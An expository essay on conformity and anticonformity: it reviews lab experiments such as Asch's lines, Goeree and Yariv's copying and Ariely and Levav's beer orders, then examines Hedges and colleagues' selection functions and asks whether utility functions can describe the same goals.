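Esteem depends on what other people think, which an ordinary payoff table can't represent because it gives each player one number for each combination of strategies. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs can also depend on beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

In one of their examples, only one player makes a choice. Ruth can send Sam flowers or chocolates. He likes both, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever she thinks he doesn't expect. In equilibrium Sam's expectation must be correct, so Ruth can't settle on either gift and has to choose at random with equal probability, as in matching pennies. If she would rather send what Sam expects, flowers and chocolates are both equilibria, as in a game where two people want to match.

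Wanting to do what others do is different from wanting to do what others expect. Suppose everyone else gives £5 for the leaving present, but the organiser expects £20 from Ruth because she has the highest salary. Ruth gives £5 if she wants to match the others and £20 if she wants to do what the organiser expects. If the organiser then lowers his expectation to £5, her gift changes only under the second goal. The two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, because people mostly expect each other to do what everyone else does.

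*Norms in Law and Economics* makes a related distinction between a *convention*, which people follow only because they expect others to, and a *norm*, which also depends on approval and disapproval. Using the standard keyboard layout is a convention, since nobody thinks worse of a person who uses another. Waiting one's turn in a queue is a norm because people disapprove of pushing in.

In a later survey of psychological games, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg discuss motives such as guilt and the wish for a good image. A guilt-averse player's payoff can be written as money minus θ times the amount by which the player falls short of what the other person expected. If the organiser expects £20, each pound Ruth holds back saves her £1 and adds θ in guilt, so she gives the full £20 if θ is above 1 and nothing if it is below. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2023), in *Incentives for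 Conformity and Anticonformity*, quote another formula, in which a conformist gets a material payoff plus a "psychological bonus" for fitting in.

People can also be wrong about what others like. Students, for example, often overestimate how much their classmates like alcohol. Christine Schroeder and Deborah Prentice reported in 1998 that students who learned how their classmates really felt about drinking drank about 40 percent less than students who heard only about the health risks. Like Keynes's competitors, the students had been trying to follow average opinion, but had misjudged it.

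### Wrong answers about lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each subject sat with a group of Asch's confederates, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject spoke. In those trials, the 123 subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 subjects at the University of Bern. Each subject sat with five confederates, who gave the wrong answer in six of ten trials. All subjects were paid 20 Swiss francs, and half also got a franc for each correct answer. Subjects made almost no errors when the confederates were right. When the confederates were wrong, subjects erred 33 percent of the time without the bonus and 25 percent with it. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, which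 records attempts to repeat Asch's work, also lists a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina with an error rate of 35.4 percent.

Matching earned these subjects nothing, and in the paid group it cost them a franc per error. The paid group still made about three-quarters as many errors as the unpaid group. A franc is not much, and Franzen and Mader acknowledge that larger payments might reduce conformity further.

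But the experiment cannot separate the other three reasons. The subjects spoke in front of five people, so they may have feared looking foolish. They may also have doubted their own eyes, since some lines were close in length. The error rate ranged from 10 to 47 percent across trials, so the particular lines mattered too.

Franzen and Mader review other studies that paid for correct answers, which have had conflicting results. In an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, payment cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Syon Bhanot and Charlotte Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and paying for correct answers made people choose the popular answer more often.

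These results make sense if people treat other people's answers as evidence. When a correct answer earns money, people who are sure of it have more reason to give it, and people who are unsure have more reason to follow a group that may know better. However, some of the studies were small, and others that Franzen and Mader review fit this explanation less well.

Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five political questions after the confederates had answered. When the group favored more power for trade unions, 72 percent of subjects did too, compared with 29 percent when the group opposed it. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. These questions have no correct answer, so learning is a less likely explanation than for the lines. But subjects who had never thought about trade unions may still have taken the others' answers as a guide.

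People sometimes conform even without an audience. In an older study by Richard Crutchfield, subjects answered anonymously whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those who believed that others had agreed, 58 percent agreed, compared with 19 percent of those who answered alone. Both groups were small, with 50 and 40 people. Franzen and Mader found that people with a greater need for approval did not conform more overall, although women with a greater need for it conformed slightly more. This is weak evidence against fear of disapproval as the reason people conform, because short questionnaires measure such traits only roughly.

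### Copying people who know nothing

In *Conformity in the lab*, Goeree and Yariv (2015) had subjects make decisions one after another. Before deciding, each subject could look at either a private signal, which was useful evidence, or the choices of earlier subjects who had not looked at a private signal, and whose choices therefore carried no useful information.

Subjects chose to see the useless choices 34 percent of the time, and 88 percent of those who did then copied them. Seeing the choices meant giving up a private signal, which lowered a subject's chance of being right. If the signal were right 70 percent of the time, for example, giving it up would reduce that chance to 50 percent. Copying did not lower it further, since any guess was then as good as another.

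To rule out the possibility that people copy in order to earn the same as everyone else, Goeree and Yariv ran another version in which the majority's choice determined everyone's pay. Subjects then chose to see the others' choices even more often, 51 percent of the time, though only 59 percent of those who looked followed the majority.

Goeree and Yariv attribute these results to a taste for following others. Subjects may instead have misunderstood what the earlier choices were worth, which they call an important concern in their online appendix (2014). They also raised the stakes fivefold, and nearly 50 percent of subjects then looked at the others' choices in both versions. Higher stakes should have reduced carelessness, but they should also have reduced the effect of a taste for following others, since indulging it cost five times as much. The result fits better with a mistaken belief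 that other people's choices must contain some information. That belief is usually correct outside the laboratory, so it might be hard to put aside.

Duffy, Hopkins, Kornienko and Ma (2019) found a similar bias in an experiment where other people's guesses could be useful. Most subjects still chose to see those guesses instead of a private signal more often than they should have.

People who already have a private signal tend to follow others too rarely. *The Wisdom Of Others*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an analysis of 13 experiments in which 2,813 participants saw both a private signal and other people's earlier choices. They should have followed the others whenever their own signal was more likely to be wrong than right. On average, they did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. People with a strong general taste for matching would have followed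 others too readily, so if such a taste exists, it seems to be weaker than people's trust in their own evidence.

### Ordering beer aloud

Ariely and Levav studied whether people avoid choosing what their companions have chosen. They collected 814 order slips from a Chinese restaurant in North Carolina, covering 2,202 diners who each ate their own dish. They shuffled the diners into random tables of the same sizes 100 times, and the real tables always had more variety than the shuffled ones. On a scale from 0 (everyone at a table ordered the same dish) to 1 (everyone ordered a different one), real tables averaged 0.952 and shuffled tables 0.925. The gap was small partly because the menu had 25 dishes, so even randomly grouped diners would rarely order the same one.

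In a second study, Ariely and Levav posed as waiters at a brewery and offered people at 100 tables a free sample of one of four beers. At half of the tables, people ordered aloud, one after another, and at the other half, each person marked a choice on a private menu. Variety was 0.84 at the tables that ordered aloud and 0.46 at the others, but the added variety left the drinkers worse off.

| | Ordered aloud, first | Ordered aloud, later | Ordered privately |
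|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the beer (0 to 10) | 7.3 | about 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Wished they had ordered another | 24% | 48% | 12% |

People who ordered first could have whatever they liked and were about as satisfied as people who ordered in private. Those who ordered later often seem to have avoided a beer they wanted because someone else had already ordered it. The waiters chose the speaking order at random in advance, so the difference can't have come from keen beer drinkers speaking first.

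A third study tested whether people order different beers to help their group learn about more of them. In 45 groups, business students tasted four wines and then ordered a full glass aloud. Some groups chose from the wines they had just tasted, so they had little left to learn, while others chose from four new wines. The groups with new wines had more variety (0.73 compared with 0.65), though the difference was only marginally significant. Even the groups with familiar wines had more variety than shuffled groups, which averaged 0.54. Groups whose members scored higher on a questionnaire about the need to be unique also had more variety. Learning therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and the wish to be or look unique seems to explain more of it.

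These studies do not show whether people wanted to be different or wanted to look different, because at the tables with more variety everyone ordered aloud. The low ratings also don't prove that people were worse off, because the survey measured how much they liked the beer. Someone who enjoyed seeming original might have rated the beer poorly and still had a better evening. But almost half of those who ordered later wished they had chosen another beer, so many of them seem to have got little pleasure from being different. *Revisiting individual choices in group settings* (Quester and Steyer, 2010) later examined whether a group's opinion and its unanimity can explain what people order.

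### Standing out to get a reward

An audience can give the same person a reason to match in one situation and to differ in another. The economist Ariel Rubinstein advises job candidates to wear jeans to interviews. In his view, a good candidate doesn't need a department that cares about clothes, and a mediocre one has no other way to get noticed. But someone who hopes to escape notice when a manager hands out an unpleasant task has reason to blend in.

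Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2025), in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward*, examine this idea in theory and in the laboratory. Suppose Ruth is in a group of three and the other two have chosen painting X. An evaluator, who has a 60 percent chance of preferring X, must pick one of the three to reward or punish. If she can, she rewards someone who shares her taste or punishes someone who doesn't.

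| Ruth's choice | Chance of being picked for a reward | Chance of being picked for a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| X, like the others | 33% | 33% |
| Y | 40% | 60% |

Ruth should choose Y if there is a reward and X if there is a punishment. If the evaluator were more than two-thirds likely to prefer X, Ruth should choose X in both cases.

Dvorak and colleagues tested 871 people. In one experiment, 396 students in groups of three answered factual questions and chose between paintings. To measure conformity, the researchers needed to know what each student would have chosen alone. If a student preferred painting X to Y and Y to Z, they predicted that she would prefer X to Z, then let her choose between X and Z after seeing the others' choices. Students went against the prediction about 27 percent of the time even when the other two disagreed with each other, so the researchers counted only changes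 beyond this rate as conformity or anticonformity.

People conformed more under the threat of punishment and less when they could earn a reward, but conformity was still the most common response. In each reward condition with facts or paintings, a statistical model identified a group, between 15 and 51 percent of participants, who moved away from the majority. Conformity was weaker still in another experiment, in which 475 students designed colours. Evaluators mostly picked people whose choices resembled the evaluators' own and paid little attention to who stood out.

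Students also conformed when no evaluator was involved. Learning from others could explain this for factual questions, since two people who agree are more likely to be right. It is a weaker explanation for paintings, so conformity about paintings is some evidence of a taste for matching. But people may also think others are good judges of art.

The experiments show clearly that prizes, information and audiences all affect how much people match or differ. The evidence that people value either for its own sake is weaker. Perhaps the best example is Morton and Ou's voters, who backed the likely winner mainly when their votes were secret, so an audience can't explain what they did.

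### Removing the reasons from Keynes's contest

Keynes's competitors have only one obvious reason to match, the prize, so anyone who kept matching without it would seem to have a taste for matching. An investor in the stock market can have all four reasons at once. She may buy a popular share because she expects to resell it at a profit, because the other buyers may know something, because her committee would blame her for missing it, or because she likes to own what others own. Removing one reason would leave the others. Keynes's idea of making share purchases permanent would stop her from buying to resell, but she might still buy to please her committee. If she could hide her purchases from the committee, her reputation would no longer be at stake, but she would still want shares that the market will value in three months. If she found out that the other buyers knew nothing, she might still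 expect the price to rise. An observer who sees only that investors all hold the same shares can't tell which of these changes would make them choose differently.

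## Can a goal be written down without payoff numbers?

A payoff table records how well each player does in each profile, but not what the player is trying to do. When Ruth, Sam and Tess all wanted to vote for the winner, the table showed that goal only as a pattern of 1s and 0s, and filling it in meant counting the votes in each profile. That is easy with eight profiles, but with 20 judges there are more than a million, and if one judge changes her goal, all her payoffs have to be worked out again.

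Jules Hedges, Paulo Oliva, Evguenia Sprits (also listed as Winschel and Shprits), Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn proposed writing down the goal itself. They split a game into two parts. An *outcome function* contains the rules and gives the result of every profile. In the voting game, it is majority rule. Each player then has a *selection function*, which returns the moves she finds acceptable in any situation she might face. The proposal appears in several papers from 2014 to 2017, including *Context dependent games as quantifiers and selection functions* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014).

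Selection functions came from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies the structure of proofs. Martín Escardó and Oliva developed them in work showing that some complicated proofs can be read as computer programs that find the equilibria of a generalised kind of game.

### What a player faces

A player's *context* is a function that gives the result of each of her possible moves, with everyone else's choices held fixed. If Sam votes for A and Tess votes for B, then in Ruth's context the winner is whoever she votes for. If Sam and Tess both vote for A, then A wins whatever Ruth does.

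With two candidates there are four possible contexts. In one of them, the winner is always the candidate Ruth votes against. That context never arises under majority rule, but it would arise if the candidate with fewer votes won.

A context leaves out many details, including how many other voters there are and who chose what. If Ruth is one of 101 voters and the other 100 split evenly, she faces the same context as when Sam and Tess split. The same selection function can therefore describe her goal in both elections, but each election would need its own payoff table.

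### Goals as selection functions

Economists usually assume that players maximise a payoff. The selection function for this is *arg max*, which returns every move that leads to the highest payoff. It also works with a ranking instead of numbers. If Ruth prefers A to B, arg max returns every vote that leads to the best result she can still bring about.

For a Keynesian player, Hedges and colleagues use *fix*, which looks for fixed points. A fixed point is a move that produces itself as the result, such as a vote for A in a context where A then wins. If p is the context and p(x) is the result of the move x, then

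fix(p) = all moves x with p(x) = x, or every move if there are none.

The minority-seeker's selection function, *non-fix*, reverses the test:

non-fix(p) = all moves x with p(x) ≠ x, or every move if there are none.

The table gives the votes that each function returns.

| Context | How the other two voted | Wants A to win (arg max) | Keynesian player (fix) | Minority-seeker (non-fix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
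| A wins regardless | both for A | A or B | A | B |
| B wins regardless | both for B | A or B | B | A |
| The winner is whoever she votes for | one each | A | A or B | A or B |
| The winner is whoever she votes against | never happens | B | A or B | A or B |

When the other two voters split, the third voter is on the winning side whichever way she votes. Fix returns both votes because both meet a Keynesian player's goal. Non-fix also returns both, but by default, because neither meets a minority-seeker's goal.

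Hedges (2016), in *Towards compositional game theory*, justifies this fallback by saying that a player with no good move is indifferent and should be satisfied with any move. He also checked by computer that the definitions match the informal descriptions of the two players. Without the fallback, non-fix would return nothing when the others split, and three minority-seekers would have no equilibrium. In a unanimous profile all three would want to switch, and in any other profile at least two would face a split and have no acceptable move.

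### Finding the equilibria

A profile is a *selection equilibrium* if each player's move is one that her selection function returns in her context. Suppose all three judges are Keynesian players, so each has the selection function fix.

In AAA, Sam and Tess both chose A, so A wins whatever Ruth does and fix returns only A. Ruth chose A, so her choice is acceptable. The same is true of Sam and Tess, so AAA is a selection equilibrium.

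In AAB, Sam chose A and Tess chose B, so Ruth's vote decides the winner. Fix therefore returns both votes for her, and her choice of A is acceptable. The same is true of Sam. But A wins whatever Tess does, because Ruth and Sam both chose it, so Fix returns only A for her. She chose B, so AAB is not a selection equilibrium.

In ABB, Sam and Tess both chose B, so B wins whatever Ruth does. Fix returns only B, but she chose A, so ABB is not a selection equilibrium either.

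Now suppose that Ruth wants A to win. Only her selection function changes, from fix to arg max. In ABB she can't stop B from winning, so arg max returns both votes and her vote for A is acceptable. For Sam and for Tess, the other two votes are split, so fix returns both votes, and ABB is now an equilibrium. The same check shows that AAA, BAA and BBB are the only other equilibria, which matches the four that the payoff table gave.

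The same method works for three different goals. Suppose Ruth is a Keynesian player, Sam is a minority-seeker and Tess wants A to win. There are three selection equilibria:

- In ABA, all three get what they want.
- In AAB, Sam is on the winning side, but if he switched to B, then B would win.
- In BBA, Sam is stuck in the same way, and Tess cannot stop B from winning.

Hedges also lists BBB, but Sam could join the losing side by switching to A, so non-fix returns only A for him. If non-fix returned nothing when no move qualified, ABA would be the only equilibrium.

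In AAB, Tess votes against her own favourite, A, which arg max allows because her vote makes no difference. Hedges handles such cases by *refining* the selection function, which means removing some of the moves it returns. If Tess votes for A whenever that is one of her acceptable moves, AAB is no longer an equilibrium, and ABA and BBA remain. The same refinement works in the game where Ruth and Sam want A to win and Tess wants B, whose equilibria were AAA, AAB and BBB. If all three vote for their favourite whenever that is an acceptable move, only AAB remains.

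### Why the result alone is not enough

Escardó and Oliva's earlier work on games described players using *quantifiers*. A quantifier takes a context and returns the acceptable results, whereas a selection function returns the acceptable moves. For example, max returns the highest payoff, and arg max returns the moves that achieve it. The name comes from logic, where "there exists" similarly takes a function that marks each option true or false and returns "true" if at least one option is true.

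Every selection function gives rise to a quantifier, which returns the results of the acceptable moves. A profile is a *quantifier equilibrium* if its result is acceptable to every player. This definition gives the wrong answer for Keynesian players. In AAB, A wins whatever Tess does, so fix returns only a vote for A. That vote results in A, so A is the only result acceptable to her. Since A won, she counts as satisfied even though she voted for B.

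Three Keynesian judges count as satisfied in every profile. If a judge can't affect the result, the actual result is the only one available, so it must be acceptable. If her vote decides the result, fix returns both votes, so both results are acceptable. The same argument works for three minority-seekers, because non-fix also returns both votes when a judge's vote decides the result. Every profile is therefore a quantifier equilibrium in both games.

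| Goals of the three judges | Quantifier equilibria | Selection equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Two want A, one wants B | 3 | 3 |
| One wants A, two are Keynesian players | 6 | 4 |
| All are Keynesian players | 8 | 2 |
| All are minority-seekers | 8 | 6 |

Hedges and colleagues report that their intuition misled them about this difference at first, and that they discovered selection equilibrium by running a Haskell program that tried every profile. The numbers in the last column match the equilibria found earlier from payoffs, which is good evidence that selection equilibrium is the right definition for these games.

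Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium. If Ruth's move is acceptable to her, the result of that move is by definition acceptable too, and it is the result that happens. The same holds for the other players.

The reverse is true when every player's selection function is *closed*, meaning that if it returns a move, it also returns every other move with the same result. If the actual result is acceptable to Ruth, some acceptable move leads to it. Her own move leads to it too, so that move is also acceptable, since her selection function is closed.

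A player with an outcome goal has a closed selection function, since she doesn't care which move produced the result. Arg max is closed, and in games with ordinary payoffs both kinds of equilibrium are the same as Nash equilibrium. Fix and non-fix are not closed. When A wins regardless of her vote, voting for A and voting for B lead to the same result, but fix returns only the vote for A and non-fix only the vote for B. Modelling coordination and differentiation goals therefore requires selection equilibrium when the result is just the name of the winner.

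### Matching a person instead of a winner

When Ruth and Sam try to meet in New York, there is no winner to match, so Hedges and colleagues let the result be a pair that records where each person went. Suppose they can go to Grand Central Terminal or the Empire State Building, and Sam goes to Grand Central. In Ruth's context, Grand Central leads to the result (Grand Central, Grand Central), and the Empire State Building leads to (Empire State, Grand Central). Ruth's selection function, a version of fix, returns the moves that equal Sam's part of the result, so it returns only Grand Central. Sam's selection function does the same with Ruth's part. The selection equilibria are the two profiles in which they meet, and the description of the game contains no payoffs of 1 or 0.

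Here the result includes Ruth's choice, so changing her choice always changes the result. Looking at results alone is therefore enough, and quantifier and selection equilibria coincide. They differ in the voting game because the result there is only the winner's name, which doesn't show who voted for whom.

In matching pennies, Ruth, who wants to match, gets fix, and Sam, who wants to differ, gets non-fix. As before, in every profile one of them would rather switch, so the game has no selection equilibrium.

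The usual solution is for both players to choose at random, but selection functions do not yet offer a general way to describe that, which Hedges calls an open problem. A player with payoffs can compare averages, so arg max extends easily to random choices. It is less clear how to extend fix. If Tess votes for A and the result is a 60 percent chance that A wins, her move and the result are different kinds of thing, so they can't be equal. In the 2014 version of their framework, Hedges and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the game back into payoffs.

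### Putting one goal before another

People often have more than one goal, and selection functions can be combined. Suppose Ruth and Sam, a couple, are each choosing between a ballet and a football match. Both care most about being together. Ruth's second priority is to see the ballet, and Sam's is to see the football.

Hedges and colleagues start with a separate selection function for each aim. One returns the moves that put the couple in the same place, another returns the moves that take Ruth to the ballet, and a third returns the moves that take Sam to the football. Ruth's combined function returns the moves that satisfy both of her aims or, if there are none, the moves that put the couple in the same place. Sam's works the same way.

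If both choose the ballet, Ruth's choice is acceptable because it lets her be with Sam and see the ballet. Sam would have to choose the ballet to be with Ruth but the football to suit his own taste. Being together takes priority, so his function returns the ballet. Both choosing the ballet is therefore a selection equilibrium, and so is both choosing the football. If Ruth goes to the ballet and Sam to the football, each would rather switch.

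The second priority has no effect here, because only one move ever keeps the couple together, but it matters when the rules change. Hedges and colleagues suppose the couple have agreed that if Sam chooses the football and Ruth isn't there, he has to leave and join her at the ballet. This agreement changes the outcome function but neither player's selection function.

| Ruth chooses | Sam chooses | Where they end up | Selection equilibrium? |
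|---|---|---|---|
| ballet | ballet | both at the ballet | yes |
| ballet | football | both at the ballet | yes |
| football | football | both at the football | no |
| football | ballet | apart | no |

If Sam chooses the football, Ruth will be with him whichever event she picks, so her second priority decides and she picks the ballet. Both going to the football is no longer an equilibrium. The agreement makes sure they meet, but it also means they always end up at the ballet, which is Ruth's favourite.

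Hedges and colleagues expect this way of combining goals to work well for realistic players with many aims, such as profit now, profit later, fairness and the environment. It may work well when the aims have a clear order, but a strict order can't describe a player who would accept a small loss on a more important goal for a large enough gain on a less important one. The voter who weighs her favourite's victory against having backed the winner makes this kind of trade-off, and so do Morris and Shin's players. Describing them still requires some measure of how much each goal matters.

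The notation also doesn't help players choose between equilibria. In the skyscraper game, people wanted above all to meet and only slightly preferred one building, much like the couple before their agreement. Selection functions correctly give this game two equilibria, one at each building, but people often failed to reach either.

### What later work added

Some later work applies selection functions to games in which players move in turn. The standard method for these games, *backward induction*, starts with the last player and works back. Suppose Ruth has to show her penny before Sam chooses his. Sam will always show the opposite side, so neither move gives Ruth a match, and fix returns both heads and tails. Escardó and Oliva found a way to combine all the players' selection functions into a single one that carries out backward induction and returns a whole course of play.

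Escardó and Oliva (2022), in *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types*, extend the method to games in which the available moves depend on earlier ones, as in noughts and crosses, where a player cannot use a taken square. They checked their proofs with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They also consider a version of the game in which players try to avoid getting three in a row. The legal moves and the outcome function stay the same, and only the players' goals are swapped. With best play, both versions end in a draw.

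Their method uses selection functions that return exactly one move, but fix, non-fix and even arg max can return several. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, use functions that return several moves to study games in which players take turns. According to *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018), game theorists still understood this extension poorly. For games in which everyone moves at once, the paper defines an operation, the *sum* of selection functions, that finds all the selection equilibria by trying every profile.

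*Compositional game theory* (2016) builds large games by joining smaller pieces called *open games*, which use selection functions. Hedges gives the joining of pieces as a reason for moving beyond arg max. Two players who each maximise their own payoff do not usually behave, as a pair, like one player who maximises something, so a theory that treats the pair as a single piece of a larger game has to allow other selection functions.

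Selection functions have also found uses in programming. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) describes a technique that lets programmers supply their own rules for making choices. In one example, a program adjusts the choices of two prisoners, each trying to reduce his own loss, until neither would change. Escardó and Oliva (2026), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations*, use quantifiers to write alpha-beta pruning, a well-known shortcut that lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the result. They prove it finds the same result and the same best play as a full search. In noughts and crosses, it cut the number of complete games the program had to evaluate by a factor of 39. The players in these examples maximise or minimise, so this work shows the notation is practical for programmers but adds little evidence about fix and non-fix.

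In *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, Ghani (2025) defines what it means for a move to be nearly acceptable under any selection function, as long as the distance between results can be measured. A move is nearly acceptable in a context if it is fully acceptable in some other context whose results are all within some tolerance of the real ones. The usual definition requires a move's payoff to be within some tolerance of the best, so it applies only to goals stated as payoffs.

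Suppose A pays 10, B pays 9 and the tolerance is 0.5. Under the usual definition, B is not good enough, because it pays 1 less than A. Under Ghani's definition it is, because B is as good as A in a context where both pay 9.5, and those payoffs are within 0.5 of the real ones. For arg max, Ghani proves that the new definition includes only moves that pay within twice the tolerance of the best. If the sets of moves are finite, it includes every move that the usual definition does.

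Ghani also shows that when two players with finitely many moves choose at the same time, approximating the whole game gives the same equilibria as approximating each player's selection function separately and then combining the results. He had not expected this. For games joined one after another, he proves only one direction of this equivalence.

For a Keynesian player voting between A and B, a small tolerance changes nothing, because no result is almost A. The definition is more useful when players choose numbers. Suppose Tess wants to guess the average in a very large group, and the average will be 40 whatever she does. With a tolerance of 0.5, every guess from 39.5 to 40.5 should be nearly acceptable, and they all are. But the definition also allows a context where a guess of 40 leads to an average of 40.3 and every other guess still leads to 40. No guess in that context equals the average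 it leads to, so fix falls back on returning every move, and even a guess of 90 counts as nearly acceptable. Using fix with approximate choices would require removing this fallback, even though it makes sense for exact ones.

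## Does this notation say anything that a utility function cannot?

A *utility function* gives a number to each thing a player might care about, and she prefers whatever has the higher number. Hedges and colleagues write that selection functions can describe goals for which no utility function exists, such as the Keynesian player's. This is true if only the result gets a number, because Tess prefers AAA to AAB although A wins in both.

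The standard answer is to assign a number to each whole profile, as a payoff table does. Hedges and colleagues accept this but object to the work of filling in the table.

### Utility from the vote and the result together

There is a cheaper answer. Let Tess's utility depend on her own vote, x, and the result, r:

u(x, r) = 1 if x = r, and 0 otherwise.

In a context p, a vote for x leads to the result p(x), so it is worth u(x, p(x)) to her.

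| Context | Worth of voting A | Worth of voting B | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins regardless | 1 | 0 | A |
| B wins regardless | 0 | 1 | B |
| The winner is whoever she votes for | 1 | 1 | A or B |
| The winner is whoever she votes against | 0 | 0 | A or B |

These are the votes that fix returns, and maximising u agrees with fix in every context. If a context has fixed points, they are worth 1 and every other move is worth 0, so maximising returns the fixed points. If it has none, every move is worth 0, so maximising returns all the moves. Hedges and colleagues had to add this fallback as a separate clause, but here it follows from maximising. For a minority-seeker, u is 1 when x and r differ, and maximising it gives non-fix in the same way.

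According to Hedges and colleagues, a modeller who uses utilities to describe a Keynesian player can either redefine the results for every player or work out the payoffs by hand for each new game. The function u requires neither, which weakens the claim that selection functions are more modular.

| Change to the game | Payoff table | Selection functions | Utility on vote and result |
|---|---|---|---|
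| Sam becomes a minority-seeker | Rewrite all of Sam's payoffs | Change Sam's function | Change Sam's function |
| The voting rule changes | Rewrite the table | Change the outcome function | Change the outcome function |
| Two more judges join | Rewrite the table | Change the outcome function and add two goals | Change the outcome function and add two goals |

The gain in modularity is real, but it comes from separating the rules from the goals, and a utility function can do that too.

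Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, grant that utilities of 1 and 0 can describe a Keynesian player. But they argue that the economist then solves the player's problem and leaves him only to choose between 1 and 0, whereas fix lets the player solve it himself. That is fair if the economist fills in a table by hand, but one can write down u without knowing who will win. They also argue that fixed points show what a Keynesian judge has in common with two friends who want to pick the same restaurant. Utilities can show this too, since a friend gets 1 if her choice equals the other friend's.

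### Goals that depend on the other options

A utility function on move and result can't express every goal. It values each move by that move and its own result, so changing a third option can't reverse the order of two moves. Under some goals, though, such a change can reverse the order. Hedges and colleagues' examples include a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine and a person who wants the result closest to the average of those available. In the table, only the value of option C changes.

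| Goal | Values of A, B, C | Choice | New values of A, B, C | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second-dearest | 20, 30, 40 | B | 20, 30, 10 | A |
| The closest to the average | 20, 30, 40 | B | 20, 30, 10 | A |
| Anything better than the average | 20, 30, 4 | A or B | 20, 30, 10 | B |

When the price of wine C falls from £40 to £10, the diner switches from B to A, although the prices of A and B haven't changed. A utility function would have to rank B at £30 both above and below A at £20. For someone who accepts anything better than average, it would have to rank A and B equally before C's price falls and B above A afterwards.

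Hedges and colleagues also describe a driver who likes several beaches equally and heads for the one with the most roads to it, in case one is jammed. How good a road is for her depends on where the other roads lead.

*Incomplete preferences* cause the same problem. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B but can't rank C against either. Hedges and colleagues let her choose any option she doesn't know to be worse than another available option. She accepts only A when choosing between A and B, but would accept either option when choosing between C and one of the others. A utility function would have to give C the same number as A and the same number as B, which would make A and B equal.

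A utility function can handle other examples that seem to need more. Hedges and colleagues say that a list of forbidden acts can't represent a person who acts illegally only if the reward is above some threshold. But a utility function that depends on both the move and the result can, if it values each act at the money it brings, minus a huge penalty when the act is illegal and pays no more than the threshold.

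Hedges and colleagues use a different test. They call a goal context-dependent if it depends on which moves lead to which results, and not just on which results are possible. The Keynesian player's goal is context-dependent in this sense, but the wine drinker's is not, since he needs only the list of prices. Yet a utility function on move and result can easily represent the Keynesian player's goal and cannot represent the wine drinker's at all. The Keynesian player, their main example of a goal beyond utility, is therefore one of the weaker examples.

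### How finely can one describe a result?

Economists knew about choices like the wine drinker's long before selection functions. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen gave two reasons why the act of choosing can matter. People may care how a choice comes about, including who makes it. Ruth, for example, might enjoy the largest slice of cake if Sam put it on her plate but refuse to take it herself. People may also have to choose before they have finished judging the options, and Ruth's trouble ranking C is an example of this.

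*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two of Sen's examples. In one, a polite guest takes the medium slice from a plate of three, but the small slice when the plate holds only the small and medium ones. In the other, a guest would rather go to tea than stay at home, but stays at home if the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both guests violate the *contraction property*, which requires that an option someone chooses from a menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. The first guest is following a rule about the menu, while the second has learned something about the host from it.

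A defender of utility theory can redescribe the options so that "the medium slice when a larger one was there" and "the medium slice when it was the largest" count as different. No option then appears on both menus, so the guest's choices can't be inconsistent. The defender can likewise describe wines by their rank on the list instead of their price, and give the second most expensive a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

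Critics worry that this method can excuse anything. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty". Philosophers have proposed three rules for when two results count as different:

- John Broome's rule is that they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one.
- James Dreier's is that the person actually does prefer one.
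- Philip Pettit's is that they differ in some property that the person wants or doesn't want.

Tess passes the last two easily. She prefers "A won and I voted for A" to "A won and I voted for B", and the property she wants is having backed the winner. She passes Broome's if it is rational to care about that. The wine drinker is a harder case. He may order the second most expensive bottle out of habit, not because he likes such bottles, and then Dreier's rule would not allow the redescription. This favours Hedges and colleagues, who say that we can use a selection function to record what he does without deciding whether he is maximising anything. Sen, whom they quote, similarly complained that preferences that merely imitate a rule of conduct are "a devised construction".

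Baccelli and Mongin don't think the three rules solve the problem. In the cake example, redescription preserves the contraction property only because the property then has nothing to apply to. They tried a fuller theory of choice under social norms, by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, and the property still held only in this trivial way. They recommend building each redescription into a proper theory and judging it by the theory's results. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a reply on his blog, prefers to keep the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility and put constraints on the utility function.

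For players like Tess, a natural constraint is on what the utility may depend on.

| What utility may depend on | Goals it can describe | Goals it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Outcome goals | Keynesian players, minority-seekers |
| The player's own move and the result | All of those | Second-dearest, closest to average, incomplete preferences |
| The player's own move and the whole context | Every goal that a selection function can describe | None of them |

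The second row still restricts a player's choices. For example, it implies that the price of a third bottle can't make Ruth switch between two others. The third row rules out no pattern of choices, because one can always give 1 to the moves the player accepts and 0 to the rest. Selection functions in general also rule out nothing, since a player may have any selection function. They yield predictions only if one chooses a particular function, such as fix, and keeps it from game to game.

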